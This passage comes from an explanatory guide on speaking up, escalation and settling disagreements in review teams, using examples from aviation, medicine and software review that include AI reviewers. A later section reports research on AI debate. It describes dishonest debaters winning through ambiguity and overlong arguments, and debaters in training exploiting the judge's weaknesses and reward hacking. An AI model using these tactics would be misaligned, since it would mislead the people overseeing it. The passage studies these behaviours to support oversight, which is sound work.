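| Problem | Five feet of water under the keel, and getting shallower | The listener dismisses the worry without learning the reason |
| Solution | Turn 30° left, towards deeper water | The listener agrees and changes nothing |
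| Request for feedback | Asks whether to call the commanding officer | The speaker wrongly assumes that the listener has understood |

The problem statement helps the officer most in checking the warning, because a glance at the depth sounder will show whether there are five feet of water. The officer can also reject the proposed turn while still accepting that the ship is in danger. Proposing a solution helps to avoid what happened on Tower Air flight 41, where the captain agreed with the first officer's doubt and carried on.

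The last part of the sample is weaker because the officer could agree to call the commanding officer and still leave the ship on its course. "Will you come left now?" is hard to answer without deciding whether to turn. A negatively worded question can also make the answer ambiguous. An earlier edition of the Australian booklet, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority's *Safety behaviors* (2021), gives an exchange in which a controller asked a pilot, "you not have my field in sight?" and the pilot replied, "Affirmative." That could mean that the pilot saw the airfield or that he didn't, and the misunderstanding led to an accident.

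The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches clinical teams nearly the same five steps, ending with "obtain an agreement". Its *Tool: Advocacy and Assertion* also advises speakers to give evidence or data. In one of its cases, a doctor decides that a heart attack patient is well enough to go home, and a nurse then finds that the patient's blood pressure and heart rate are much higher than they should be. AHRQ leaves the wording to the reader, but with invented readings, the nurse might say: "Doctor, I'm concerned about Mr Hall's discharge. His blood pressure was 178 over 104 ten minutes ago, and it was 132 over 80 this morning. I'd like to repeat the reading and do a heart tracing. Will you hold the discharge until we have both?" As AHRQ points out, the doctor has done nothing wrong. The new reading gives the doctor a reason to change the decision without admitting a mistake.

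### Concerned, uncomfortable, safety

A shorter form uses three phrases of increasing strength, known by their initials as CUS. In AHRQ's *Tool: CUS*, the speaker first states a concern, then explains why they are uncomfortable, and, if the matter is still unresolved, calls it a safety issue and explains how it affects safety. If nobody acknowledges it, the speaker should notify a supervisor. AHRQ compares the phrases to "danger", "warning" and "caution" on signs.

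Like those words, the phrases work only if people know what they mean. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* page recommends that everyone in the organisation learn to recognise them. Some employers also require staff to respond to a phrase. According to the shipping news site gCaptain, airline policy requires a captain to acknowledge and consider whatever follows the words "I have a concern".

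A reserved phrase might have helped on the flight to Lubbock. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that other captains told investigators the first officer often asked questions about skills she already had. So her captain may have heard "should I go around?" as one more request for reassurance.

The phrases can also escalate a disagreement without making it clearer. In a role-play script from the Minnesota Hospital Association, a surgeon notices a patient's blood pressure falling and tells the anaesthetist, "I am concerned about the blood pressure." The anaesthetist says it is fine. The surgeon becomes "really uncomfortable", hears again that it is fine, and then calls it a safety issue and asks for back-up. Neither ever states the blood pressure. The anaesthetist learns only that the surgeon is increasingly worried, and a colleague who came to help would have to start from the beginning.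 In AHRQ's own example, by contrast, a nurse on a maternity ward follows "I am concerned" with the patient's vital signs, and says she is uncomfortable with late decelerations, a pattern of drops in the baby's heart rate.

### From a probe to an emergency warning

Graded assertiveness means starting gently and becoming more direct if the listener does not respond. Geraghty's *PACE Assertiveness* lists the four steps of a common version, PACE, as probe, alert, challenge and emergency, and describes their purpose as matching directness to urgency. In other versions the last step is "escalate". In ARCC, a similar sequence that the Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) lists beside CUS, the speaker asks a question, requests a change, states a concern and finally uses the chain of command.

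According to LITFL's *Speaking Up*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, the gentle start lets the junior avoid provoking a defensive reply and gives the senior a chance to correct a mistake and save face. The junior may also learn that the senior had a good reason.

The Nautical Institute's *The PACE model and assertiveness* shows the steps in a conversation on a ship, where a chief officer tells a crew member to enter an empty freshwater tank and clean it.

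1. *Probe.* The third officer asks why they are not testing the air in the tank first. The chief officer answers that the tank held only fresh water.
2. *Alert.* The third officer warns that there may be too little oxygen to breathe. The chief officer says that the doors have been open for 12 hours.
3. *Challenge.* The third officer cites the procedure, which requires a test and a checklist. The chief officer says that the ship leaves in two hours.
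4. *Escalate.* The third officer says that it isn't safe and that he will contact the captain.

Each step brings out another of the chief officer's reasons, so the third officer knows what he must answer. But none of the reasons is a measurement. Twelve hours with the doors open makes the air more likely to be safe, but a gas meter would show whether it is. The Institute describes the challenge step as offering an alternative, and a better one would have been, "I'll fetch the meter and test the air now." That would also have dealt with the chief officer's worry about the deadline.

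Climbing the steps takes time, and LITFL's page acknowledges that emergencies may leave no room for niceties. The flight engineer at Tenerife had only seconds and should have started near the top. The Coast Guard guide classes asking task-related questions as assertive but expressing a concern as a question as passive. The difference is probably whether the speaker wants an answer or is hiding an objection, and a listener can't always tell which. A speaker who starts with a question can reduce this problem by including the fact behind it, for example, "Pan Am hasn't reported clear yet, has he?"

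### Whether training helps people speak up

Training courses often teach these forms on the assumption that people who know the words will use them. Raemer, Kolbe, Minehart and colleagues (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, tested this in a randomised trial of 71 fully qualified anaesthetists from five institutions, held at a simulation centre in Boston. Thirty-five attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and the other 36 attended it afterwards.

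Mass General Brigham's trial record, *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, describes a workshop that covered the reasons for speaking up, conversational techniques, a set form of words and role-play. The comparison group had a lesson on resuscitation instead. The test that followed was a simulated operation in which the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone inappropriately, and a fellow anaesthetist ordered the wrong treatment for an air bubble in a vein.

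Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the three events. The trial was small, so if half of the untrained anaesthetists had spoken up in an event, about 80% of the trained ones would have had to do so for the trial to detect the difference reliably. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. The trial also tested only one short session.

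In the discussions afterwards, the hurdles participants mentioned most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions. They said that a set form of words helped, among other things. The plank experiment showed that people are poor judges of their own speaking up, so the observed behaviour should count for more than these answers. But the answers suggest that the workshop may have failed because learning how to phrase a concern does little for someone who isn't sure there is a problem.

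ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012) summarises an earlier observational study with more hopeful results. Thirty-one teams of one nurse and one trainee anaesthetist dealt with eight unusual events in a simulation, and the teams that used speak-up techniques performed better technically. But nobody assigned teams to use the techniques, so skilled teams may simply have been better at both speaking up and the technical work.

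After Lubbock, the NTSB recommended role-playing or simulator exercises for first officers because lectures don't give people practice. The Boston workshop included role-play and still had no measurable effect, so practice in one short session is probably not enough. The NTSB also wanted captains to learn to support first officers who speak up. *Assertiveness and Responsiveness in Teams* (Van Ginkel, de Jong and colleagues, 2014) gives some support for this second recommendation. In the study, the pilot and observer in each of 67 Dutch naval helicopter crews rated each other after a simulator flight. The higher the pilot's rank, the less assertive the observer and the less responsive the pilot. Crews with responsive members had more confidence in their team. These are ratings rather than measured results, and they don't show that training pilots to respond would catch more errors.

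### A form for written findings

Many reviews happen in writing, where people have time to look things up and a program can check some of what they write. Here, a finding is a written assertion by a person or an AI about a particular piece of work. The form proposed below extends the spoken forms with an exact location, a confidence level and a way to prove the finding wrong.

| Field | Work it spares the reader | What a program can test |
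|---|---|---|
| Claim | Guessing what the reviewer thinks is wrong | Whether another finding already covers the same place |
| Exact place | Searching the document or code | Whether that page or line exists in the version under review |
| Evidence, quoted or reproduced | Reconstructing the reasoning | Whether the quotation appears there, and whether the failing test really fails |
| Consequence if true | Working out whether it matters | Usually nothing |
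| Confidence | Treating a hunch like a certainty | How often earlier findings with the same confidence proved right |
| What would refute it | Thinking of a decisive check | The result, if the check is a search or a test |
| Action requested | Deciding what reply to give | Whether anyone has replied |

The fields save the most time when many findings are wrong. Of the 135 flags in the earlier example, 95 were false alarms. If the fields cut the time a colleague needs to investigate each flag from 20 minutes to three, the total falls from 45 hours to less than seven.

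The evidence field should record what the reviewer saw, separately from what the reviewer concluded. After an explosion at the Sago coal mine in West Virginia in 2006, rescuers wearing breathing apparatus reported that they had found 12 men and were checking them for vital signs. According to the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, the command centre understood that the men were alive and passed this on without checking. About four hours later, the families learned that all 12 were dead. If the report had used separate entries for the number of men found and the number with a pulse, it would have been easier to notice that the second was missing.

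For software, a program can run the reviewer's test on the code before and after the change. If the test passes on the old code and fails on the new, the change probably caused the fault. If it fails on both, the fault was already there, which may be a reason to fix it but not to block this change. If it passes on both, the reviewer has not yet reproduced the problem. A program can also check whether a quoted blood result matches the patient's record, including the date and units.

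These checks have limits. A test can fail because it contains a mistake, like the official test with a typing error in the coding contest described earlier. A quotation can also be real while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong, as in the fact-checking study. A program can still remove findings whose evidence doesn't exist, so that people spend their time on whether the rest is relevant.

Reviewers are most likely to leave out the field for what would refute the finding. In the conversation about the water tank, a normal oxygen reading would have ended the argument in the chief officer's favour. If the third officer had named that test at the start, the two could have run it instead of repeating themselves.

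### "This number looks odd"

Suppose the payment change cuts the program's wait for the bank's response from 90 seconds to 30, because customers had complained of slow payments. The junior engineer comments on the new line, "This number looks odd." The senior engineer might reply that 30 seconds is standard, and the discussion would probably end there.

To turn the remark into an assertion, the junior engineer has to ask why the number looks odd. The answer is the old fault, in which the program sent a payment twice because it had not waited long enough. The bank's manual gives the time it needs to confirm a payment, and a simulated bank that answers slowly will show what the new code does. The finding, with invented details, then reads:

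- Claim: The program can charge a customer twice when the bank is slow.
- Place: Line 48 of the payment settings, in the version under review.
- Evidence: The line sets the wait to 30 seconds, after which the program sends the payment again. The bank's manual allows 60 seconds for confirmation. When a simulated bank answered after 45 seconds, it recorded two charges. With the old setting it recorded one.
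- Consequence: A customer whose payment takes longer than 30 seconds to confirm may pay twice.
- Confidence: 85%.
- What would refute it: The real bank recognises a repeated request and ignores it.
- Action: Keep the 90-second wait until the bank has told us how it treats repeated requests.

The senior engineer can check the manual and rerun the test in a few minutes. The only open question is how the bank treats repeated requests, which one message to the bank will settle. The finding also explains why the automated tests passed, since their simulated bank always answers immediately.

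The AI reviewer posts 12 remarks, including "consider improving error handling" and "rounding may cause issues". Five are about style and don't affect customers. Two give no location in the code. One quotes a line that is not in the code. Two come with tests that pass, so the tests don't reproduce any fault. A program can catch the last three kinds, but the AI or a person has to pick out the remarks about style.

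Two findings remain. First, the new code rounds the card fee to the nearest penny, while the refund calculation in another file still rounds it down. On an order of £19.90 with a 2.5% fee, the customer pays £20.40 and gets back £20.39. Second, an order with a full discount now sends the bank a charge of £0.00, which the bank rejects. Each finding comes with a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. Only the AI had evidence of the rounding mismatch, and the original list mentioned it so vaguely that nobody would have investigated.

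Some of the ten discarded remarks may still be right. A fault that depends on two servers acting at the same instant might appear once in thousands of runs, so a passing test is weak evidence against it. The team can keep such remarks in a separate list of questions. How sure a reviewer should be before posting a finding depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do, which a later section covers.

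### How the form can fail

People may fill in the fields without thinking. Van Ginkel and colleagues describe anecdotal evidence of a similar problem in closed-loop communication, in which the listener repeats a message back to confirm it. They say the repetition can become automatic, so it no longer shows that the listener has understood. In a written review, the signs might be a confidence of 80% on every finding or the same refutation pasted into each one. A team can make only the place and the evidence compulsory, and drop any field that readers never use.

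A demanding form may also discourage the people it should help from speaking up. The junior engineer could see that the number was odd before being able to say why, and uncertainty was one of the main hurdles that Raemer and colleagues heard about. Reviewers should therefore have a lower grade available, the question, which needs only the location and what the reviewer expected to find there. "Line 48: why 30 seconds? I expected more than the bank's 60" is enough. Similarly, according to OPSGROUP's *How many pilots can stick their hand up*, a major airline encourages its pilots to say "I am uncomfortable" when they sense that something is wrong but can't yet identify it.

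People can hide firm objections in the lower grade, as happened at Lubbock. Asking for a probability with every question makes this harder. A question marked 10% is probably curiosity, while one marked 85% is an objection phrased as a question out of politeness. An AI system can then help the junior member fill in the rest, such as by finding the page of the manual or writing the test.

An AI can also fill in all seven fields within seconds and be wrong. Its answer looks more thorough than the junior engineer's question, so people may rely on it too much. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested AI alerts with 23 pilots in simulations of fatal accidents. A simple system that gave alerts sparingly greatly improved safety, but a naive version could increase the number of fatal accidents because the language model made things up.

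In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA paper on applying cockpit teamwork training to automation, Shively, Lachter and colleagues point out that automation will not be afraid to speak up, and that the hard part is getting people to listen appropriately. They recommend that pilots be able to examine the logic behind an alert or suggestion. In a review team, a program should check the place, quotations and tests in an AI's finding before any person sees it. The page can then show the evidence first and hide the AI's claim and confidence until the reader has formed a view, following the evidence-only display that helped fact-checkers.

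This gives less protection when no program can test the evidence, as when an AI argues that a pattern in a patient's notes points to a missed diagnosis. The AI may quote three real entries and leave out a fourth that explains them. A colleague who has not read the finding can interpret the same notes in writing, and the team can compare that interpretation with the AI's.

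## Escalating a challenge and settling the disagreement

Even a well-supported finding may change nothing if the person who receives it is free to ignore it. A challenge is an assertion that a particular person must answer before work continues. Escalation is a fixed next step if that person doesn't answer it properly, such as repeating the challenge more strongly or calling in a third reviewer. Teams should agree on that step beforehand so that a junior member doesn't have to decide under pressure whether a disagreement justifies going over a colleague's head.

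### The two-challenge rule

The best-known form of escalation comes from aviation. Marjorie Stiegler, an anaesthesiologist writing on KevinMD, quotes the procedure from an Army aviation manual. The pilot who is not flying first asks whether the pilot flying is aware of the aircraft's unsafe position. If the pilot flying doesn't acknowledge the question, the other pilot challenges again, and takes the controls if there is still no response.

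That wording covers a pilot who fails to respond, but not one who answers and carries on. United Airlines had a wider rule, which most crews had adopted, according to Pope's *Order in the Cockpit* (1988). It told crews to suspect "subtle incapacitation", in which someone looks well but thinks less clearly, if a colleague did not respond appropriately to two spoken warnings. Most flight managers added that the other pilot would take over if safety was about to be compromised. Pope worried that a healthy captain might fight for the controls, so for deviations with no medical cause, managers changed the sentence to require only that the other pilot be prepared to take over.

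A crash in Canada showed the gap this leaves. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB highlights worldwide problem with unstable approaches* (2014) reports that First Air flight 6560 struck a hill about one nautical mile east of the runway at Resolute Bay on 20 August 2011. The board's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002* describes a first officer who saw the aircraft drifting to the right of its path and tried many times to change the captain's mind. The captain replied but continued past two points at which the crew should have abandoned the landing. The first officer directly told him to abandon it only when an automatic alarm sounded, with the aircraft about 300 feet above the airport. The captain called for climbing power within four seconds, but it was too late.

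First Air had a two-communication rule that let a first officer take control from an incapacitated captain. The investigators concluded that stress and workload had subtly incapacitated this captain, but that the first officer probably didn't recognise it because the captain was still talking and steering. They cite three other occurrences in which a first officer warned of danger but did not take over, all at companies with some form of the rule. We can't tell from accident reports how often the rule has worked, but these show that a junior pilot may struggle to recognise when a senior one is incapacitated.

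Flying's *The Human Factor* describes an escalation procedure that needs no diagnosis. The crew agrees in advance how far the aircraft may stray from its proper speed and path. The monitoring pilot announces any deviation beyond the limit, and announces it again if the other pilot has not corrected it. If there is still no effective correction, the monitoring pilot takes the controls and breaks off the landing. A captain's reassuring reply does not delay the takeover if the deviation remains uncorrected. A review team can likewise escalate whenever the evidence remains unanswered, however confident the reply.

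In medicine, the last step is usually a call for help. AHRQ tells staff to voice a concern at least twice, then go to a supervisor and up the chain of command, and to tell the whole team that they have asked for more input. It recommends keeping this rule for situations with a high risk of harm. In its example from a care home, an aide stops a colleague from serving a regular meal to Mrs Peters, who has just had a tooth out. The colleague points to the menu card, which says "regular diet". The aide objects again, adding that the nurse has ordered soft food, and the colleague takes the tray back to his supervisor. The aide doesn't have to take the tray from him, and Mrs Peters won't eat the wrong meal while the supervisor checks.

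### What an AI does instead of taking over

Taking the controls works in a cockpit because the person who takes over is a trained pilot and has an agreed safe fallback, which is to climb away and try again. An AI reviewer could perhaps rewrite the payment change and release its own version, but nobody would have reviewed that version. It is better for a review team to give the AI the weaker powers of putting a hold on release or calling a third reviewer.

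The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system in US fighter aircraft that takes control when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The system has saved several lives, although it may also make pilots complacent. The report accepts that an AI may have to act by itself when time is too short, but it warns that people lose track of a task when a machine does all of it, and then cope badly when the machine fails. The fighter system acts when a pilot has only seconds and few would dispute what to do, whereas reviewers of a payment change usually have hours and disagree about the right action.

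A hold should block only the step that is hard to reverse. If a team is replacing a payment program, for example, the old one keeps running while the new one waits. The AI can place the hold, but neither the AI nor the author of the change can lift it. A named person lifts it after reading the answer to the challenge.

This still gives an AI's finding considerable power before anyone has examined it. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) object to a similar power in scientific reviewing, arguing that whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a decision, and that an independent evaluator should check its evidence before it counts. They have not tested this proposal in an experiment. A team can respect both concerns by starting the hold at once and having a second reviewer check the evidence within a few hours. The hold should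 not expire automatically, because colleagues could then defeat it by waiting.

Holds work less well in medicine, because delay can harm the patient. If an AI questions a transfusion for someone who is bleeding heavily, it should call a senior doctor while treatment continues. The team should therefore agree on a safe fallback for each kind of decision before work starts, and use a hold only where waiting is safer than going ahead.

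### The duty to answer

Pope cites a 1981 NASA study in which crews who acknowledged one another's remarks more often made fewer errors, though this may be because good crews do both. Acknowledging a remark is also a minimal response, and the First Air captain did that much. At one point he told the first officer that something similar had happened to another pilot. The investigators think he may have misremembered the story, because the other crew had broken off the landing and solved the problem at a safe altitude.

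A challenge should therefore have only three permitted answers: accept it, refute it with evidence, or defer it to a named person with a date. The table shows each answer applied to the finding that the new 30-second wait could charge a customer twice.

| Answer | What it looks like | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The author restores the 90-second wait and reruns the test with a slow bank, which now records one charge | "Good point, I'll bear it in mind" |
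| Refute | The author sends the same request twice to the bank's test system and attaches the log, which shows one charge | "30 seconds is standard" |
| Defer | The release keeps the 90-second wait, and Priya asks the bank about repeated requests by Friday | "We'll keep an eye on it" |

A team that defers a decision on a challenge also has to decide what happens in the meantime. If the team released the 30-second wait and asked the bank afterwards, it would in effect have rejected the challenge.

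With these answers in place, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. The reviewer sends the finding to the person who can change the decision, and the step it concerns goes on hold.
2. That person accepts, refutes or defers within a set time, such as four working hours.
3. If no answer comes, or the answer does not deal with the evidence, the reviewer challenges once more and points out what the reply left unanswered.
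4. If the second reply is no better, a program sends the case to a third reviewer who has not yet judged it, and notifies the whole team.
5. The third reviewer reads the evidence on both sides, then decides or orders a test.
6. Anyone who still disagrees records a dissent, and the team acts on the decision.

The fourth step is automatic so that the junior member doesn't have to choose to embarrass a colleague. Someone still has to judge in the third step whether a reply addresses the evidence, but that is easier than judging whether the colleague is fit to decide.

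A dissent record should give the claim and its evidence, who overruled it and why, and what later event would show who was right. The junior engineer might write that there is still a 20% chance of double charges, and that the team should count refunds after a month. Wang and colleagues want influential reviews that turn out to be poorly supported to stay visible. Overruled objections that turn out to be right should stay visible too. Some people may dissent from everything to protect themselves, but comparing their stated probabilities with the outcomes will reveal this.

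### How breast screening settles disagreements

Standard breast screening in Sweden and Germany uses a similar procedure on a large scale. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately. In the German programme, if either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Several programmes have now added AI to this arrangement.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest randomised trial, which assigned 105,934 women in Sweden either to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI sorted mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and it helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that about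 15 in every 1,000 healthy women had a false alarm. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, adds that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Those percentages count a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it between screening rounds or within two years. Such cancers fell only slightly, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. Cancers found at screening rose much more, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, so most of the improvement came from finding additional cancers. Some of these would presumably have been diagnosed more than two years later or never have caused trouble. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancers than that it prevents late diagnoses.

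#### Cases that only the AI flagged

Radiologists in the Swedish trial could see the AI's marks as they worked, so the trial doesn't show how people treat an AI that disagrees with them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case that either radiologist or the AI flagged went to a meeting of the two readers and a programme director, who could then see the AI's marks.

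| Who flagged the case | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist | 1,403 | 689 (49%) | 105 |
| Only the AI | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |

The second row shows the results with AI added minus those of double reading. Adding AI led to about 86 extra discussions and 15 extra recalls for each additional cancer found. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, so replacing either with the other would have meant missing some cancers.

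The meeting dismissed 712 of the cases that only the AI had flagged. Lehnen and colleagues counted every dismissed case as cancer-free, so the study would not show any cancers the meeting missed. The two radiologists who had just passed the image were also two of the three members of the meeting that reviewed the AI's flag. A team could avoid this overlap by sending such cases to people who have not yet given an opinion.

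ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 54,991 women, suggests that meetings may be stricter with an AI than with a colleague. The meetings recalled 57.2% of the women flagged by two radiologists, 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. But recalls that began with the AI proved to be cancer more often than those that began with one radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* puts the difference at 85%. If radiologists recalled only the most convincing of the AI's cases, they may have dismissed some cancers among the rest.

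Reviewers can also be right to doubt an AI's challenge. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes an evaluation of nearly 10,000 mammograms in which an AI flagged 1,135 cases that radiologists had passed. Only one of those women was recalled, and she did not have cancer. The 139 cases that only the radiologists had flagged included eight cancers. How useful an AI's challenges are depends heavily on the software and where people use it, so a team should record who raised each flag and what became of it, including a sample of the flags it dismissed.

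### Debate and cross-examination

Radiologists who disagree can order a biopsy, but some reviewers have to settle a question that no available test will answer and that they don't understand well. In 2018, researchers proposed debate, a formal procedure for this situation, as a form of amplified oversight.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran it in this form:

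1. A person reads two answers to a question, picks one and states how confident they are.
2. Two copies of an AI model each receive one of the answers to defend.
3. Both write an opening argument of up to 100 words at the same time. They then read each other's and reply, for three turns each.
4. The person reads the exchange and chooses again.

The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question, because the debaters narrow their dispute to a point that the judge can check. In the payment example, a judge who can't read code could still read a bank log that shows whether there was one charge or two.

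#### Why vague and very long arguments win

Barnes and Christiano reported early debate experiments with people in 2020, and AISI describes two ways that dishonest debaters won in them. One was to use ambiguous language. A debater might argue that "the bank handles repeated requests". If the opponent shows that the bank processes both requests, the debater says that is what "handles" meant. If the opponent shows that the bank ignores the second, the debater says "handles" meant that instead.

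Barnes and Christiano's remedy for ambiguous claims was cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the claim, for example asking whether two identical requests produce one charge or two. The copy doesn't know which meaning the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the convenient one. People can't be copied, so the method is hard to test in human debates. A review team can approximate it by having people define their terms in writing before anyone replies.

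The second way was to use an argument so long that nobody could find the flaw in it. Suppose an AI defends a release with 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The opponent can correctly say that the argument probably contains a mistake, but a judge who inspects any one step will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. Theorists have worked out when a newer scheme, prover-estimator debate, can avoid this problem, but AISI lists it as untested in practice. Until a better method exists, a team can limit the length of arguments and keep a hold in place if nobody can check the argument for lifting it.

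#### What happened with human judges

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people through an online platform and asked them about obscure scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general subject. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, and participants could question it. Participants' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

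The gain is statistically significant, but judges still scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies, and with groups of that size the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance. The result supports debate as a way of correcting some false beliefs, but not letting one judge's verdict decide an important release.

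Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that help to explain when debate is useful. Short debates didn't help people answer reading questions when the debaters could not show the judge the full text. When debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, people did better with debate than with a consultant. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in the human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from an opponent who brings out facts the judge lacks, as in a hidden profile. Two AI reviewers arguing from the same incomplete file would help a judge much less.

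AI models gained less as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Both models are now several releases old. Debate may also help less as the ability gap between the overseer and the supervised system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 tests in which debate did best of four oversight games at a given skill gap, but all four worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

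Researchers have also begun to use debate in training, by rewarding a model when it convinces the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that this improved accuracy in mathematics, but that debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

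### When discussion may stop

A group that holds a hidden profile can agree within a minute, so agreement alone is a poor reason to stop. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a controller for groups of AI agents that decides after each message what should happen next. Each agent privately reports the probability it gives each answer. The controller then considers how unsure the group is, how far its members disagree, whether the last message repeated old information, whether it added an important new fact, how long the discussion has run, and whether the group has agreed too early.

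The score for agreeing too early is *p* × (1 − *G*), where *p* is the group's average probability for its favourite answer and *G*, from 0 to 1, measures how much new evidence the last message added. The score is zero unless *p* is above 0.70, *G* is below 0.30, and the discussion is in its first few rounds. If the payment reviewers think, on average, that the change has a 90% chance of being sound, and the last message was "tests pass, looks good" with a *G* of 0.1, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When the junior engineer mentions the old double charges, *G* might rise to 0.8, and the score would drop to zero.

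The controller can have an agent question the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, or it can call on an agent that has said little. The simplest version follows fixed rules and allows a vote only once a minimum number of rounds has passed, the leading answer is well ahead, disagreement is low and the early-agreement score is zero. It averaged 83% correct across 12 models on the HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26% when agents took turns. Removing the controller's ability to call on quiet agents hurt performance most. Removing the challenge to the leading answer hurt much less, which fits the earlier evidence that an assigned devil's advocate without new facts adds little.

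Babu and colleagues also provide a statistical guarantee. Before the controller acts, a program tries each possible action and measures how far the controller's choice falls short of the best one. If the shortfall exceeds a threshold set from past discussions, the program replaces the choice. The guarantee covers only this shortfall, based on the method's own scoring of a discussion, and not whether the final answer is right. A team of people couldn't use this method because they can't test four versions of a colleague's next remark before choosing one.

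They also compared a version in which a language model could call the vote with one in which it couldn't. Both versions averaged 80%. The smallest model fell from 33% to 22% when it could stop early, while the larger DeepSeek model rose from 96% to 100%. These results don't support their explanation that small models gain from stopping early and large ones from talking longer.

Another weakness for people who want to borrow the method is that its early-agreement score switches off after a few rounds, so a group that repeats itself for long enough can pass. A human team would be safer deciding when to stop by what has happened in the discussion than by how long it has taken. Discussion can end when every challenge has one of the three answers, each member has been asked directly about what they alone might know, and members' private estimates have stopped changing in response to the last new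 fact. If time runs out first, the hold stays on or the case goes to a third reviewer.

When discussion stops, a vote seems better than pressing for consensus. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of people judging a debate got 63.0% of answers right before discussing it and 62.2% afterwards. They had all read the same debate, so they had little new evidence to share. A review team whose members know different things needs to talk, but once they have shared what they know, more discussion may add little. Combining separate judgments by a confidence-weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Confidence also helped identify which cases were settled. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, so a team could send the less confident cases to someone else.

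### Giving in, and sharing a blind spot

Pressure to agree makes challengers give in, possibly even when they are right. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and instructed some to hold a true belief and others a false one. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time when the panel could end in disagreement, and 53.8% of the time when it had to agree. Without forced agreement, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven built from different models, the pattern reversed, with 11.1% abandoning a correct answer and 27.8% correcting a wrong one. Planted beliefs may be easier or harder to shake than real ones, so the exact figures matter less than the effect of forcing agreement. This is partly why the procedure above allows a recorded dissent. A challenger should also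 withdraw only if they can name the evidence that changed their mind.

A third reviewer can miss the same things the first two missed. In the German study, an average radiologist found 7 of 14 lobular cancers, which are often hard to see on a mammogram, and the AI found 13. If two radiologists have cleared an image of one of these cancers, a third may well clear it too. With triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, the average radiologist found 10 of 12 and the AI only 8, so a second AI would be the weaker choice there. These numbers are small, but a team can make the same comparison with its own past errors and choose a third reviewer who tends to catch what the first two miss.

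A third opinion with the same blind spot adds almost no evidence, as with approvals that rest on the same facts. For the payment change, the team should ask someone to test the bank's behaviour, because another reading of the same code would probably lead to the same conclusion as the first.

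## Setting how readily to raise an alarm

Each challenge takes a colleague time to read and answer, and may delay a release. If the AI reviewer challenges every line that looks slightly odd, the team will spend its days answering and may stop reading the challenges. If it raises only what it is nearly certain of, the rounding mismatch in the refund calculation may reach customers. The alarm threshold is how probable an error must seem before a reviewer raises it. A team can work out roughly where to set it by estimating the harm done by errors and the time lost to checks and false alarms.

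### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer can miss an error because they cannot tell faulty work from sound work, or because they suspect a fault but want more certainty before mentioning it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, measures these two causes separately.

Suppose a reviewer forms a level of suspicion about each software change. Faulty changes usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and the threshold is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer raises a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more faulty changes but also flags more sound ones, and it doesn't change sensitivity.

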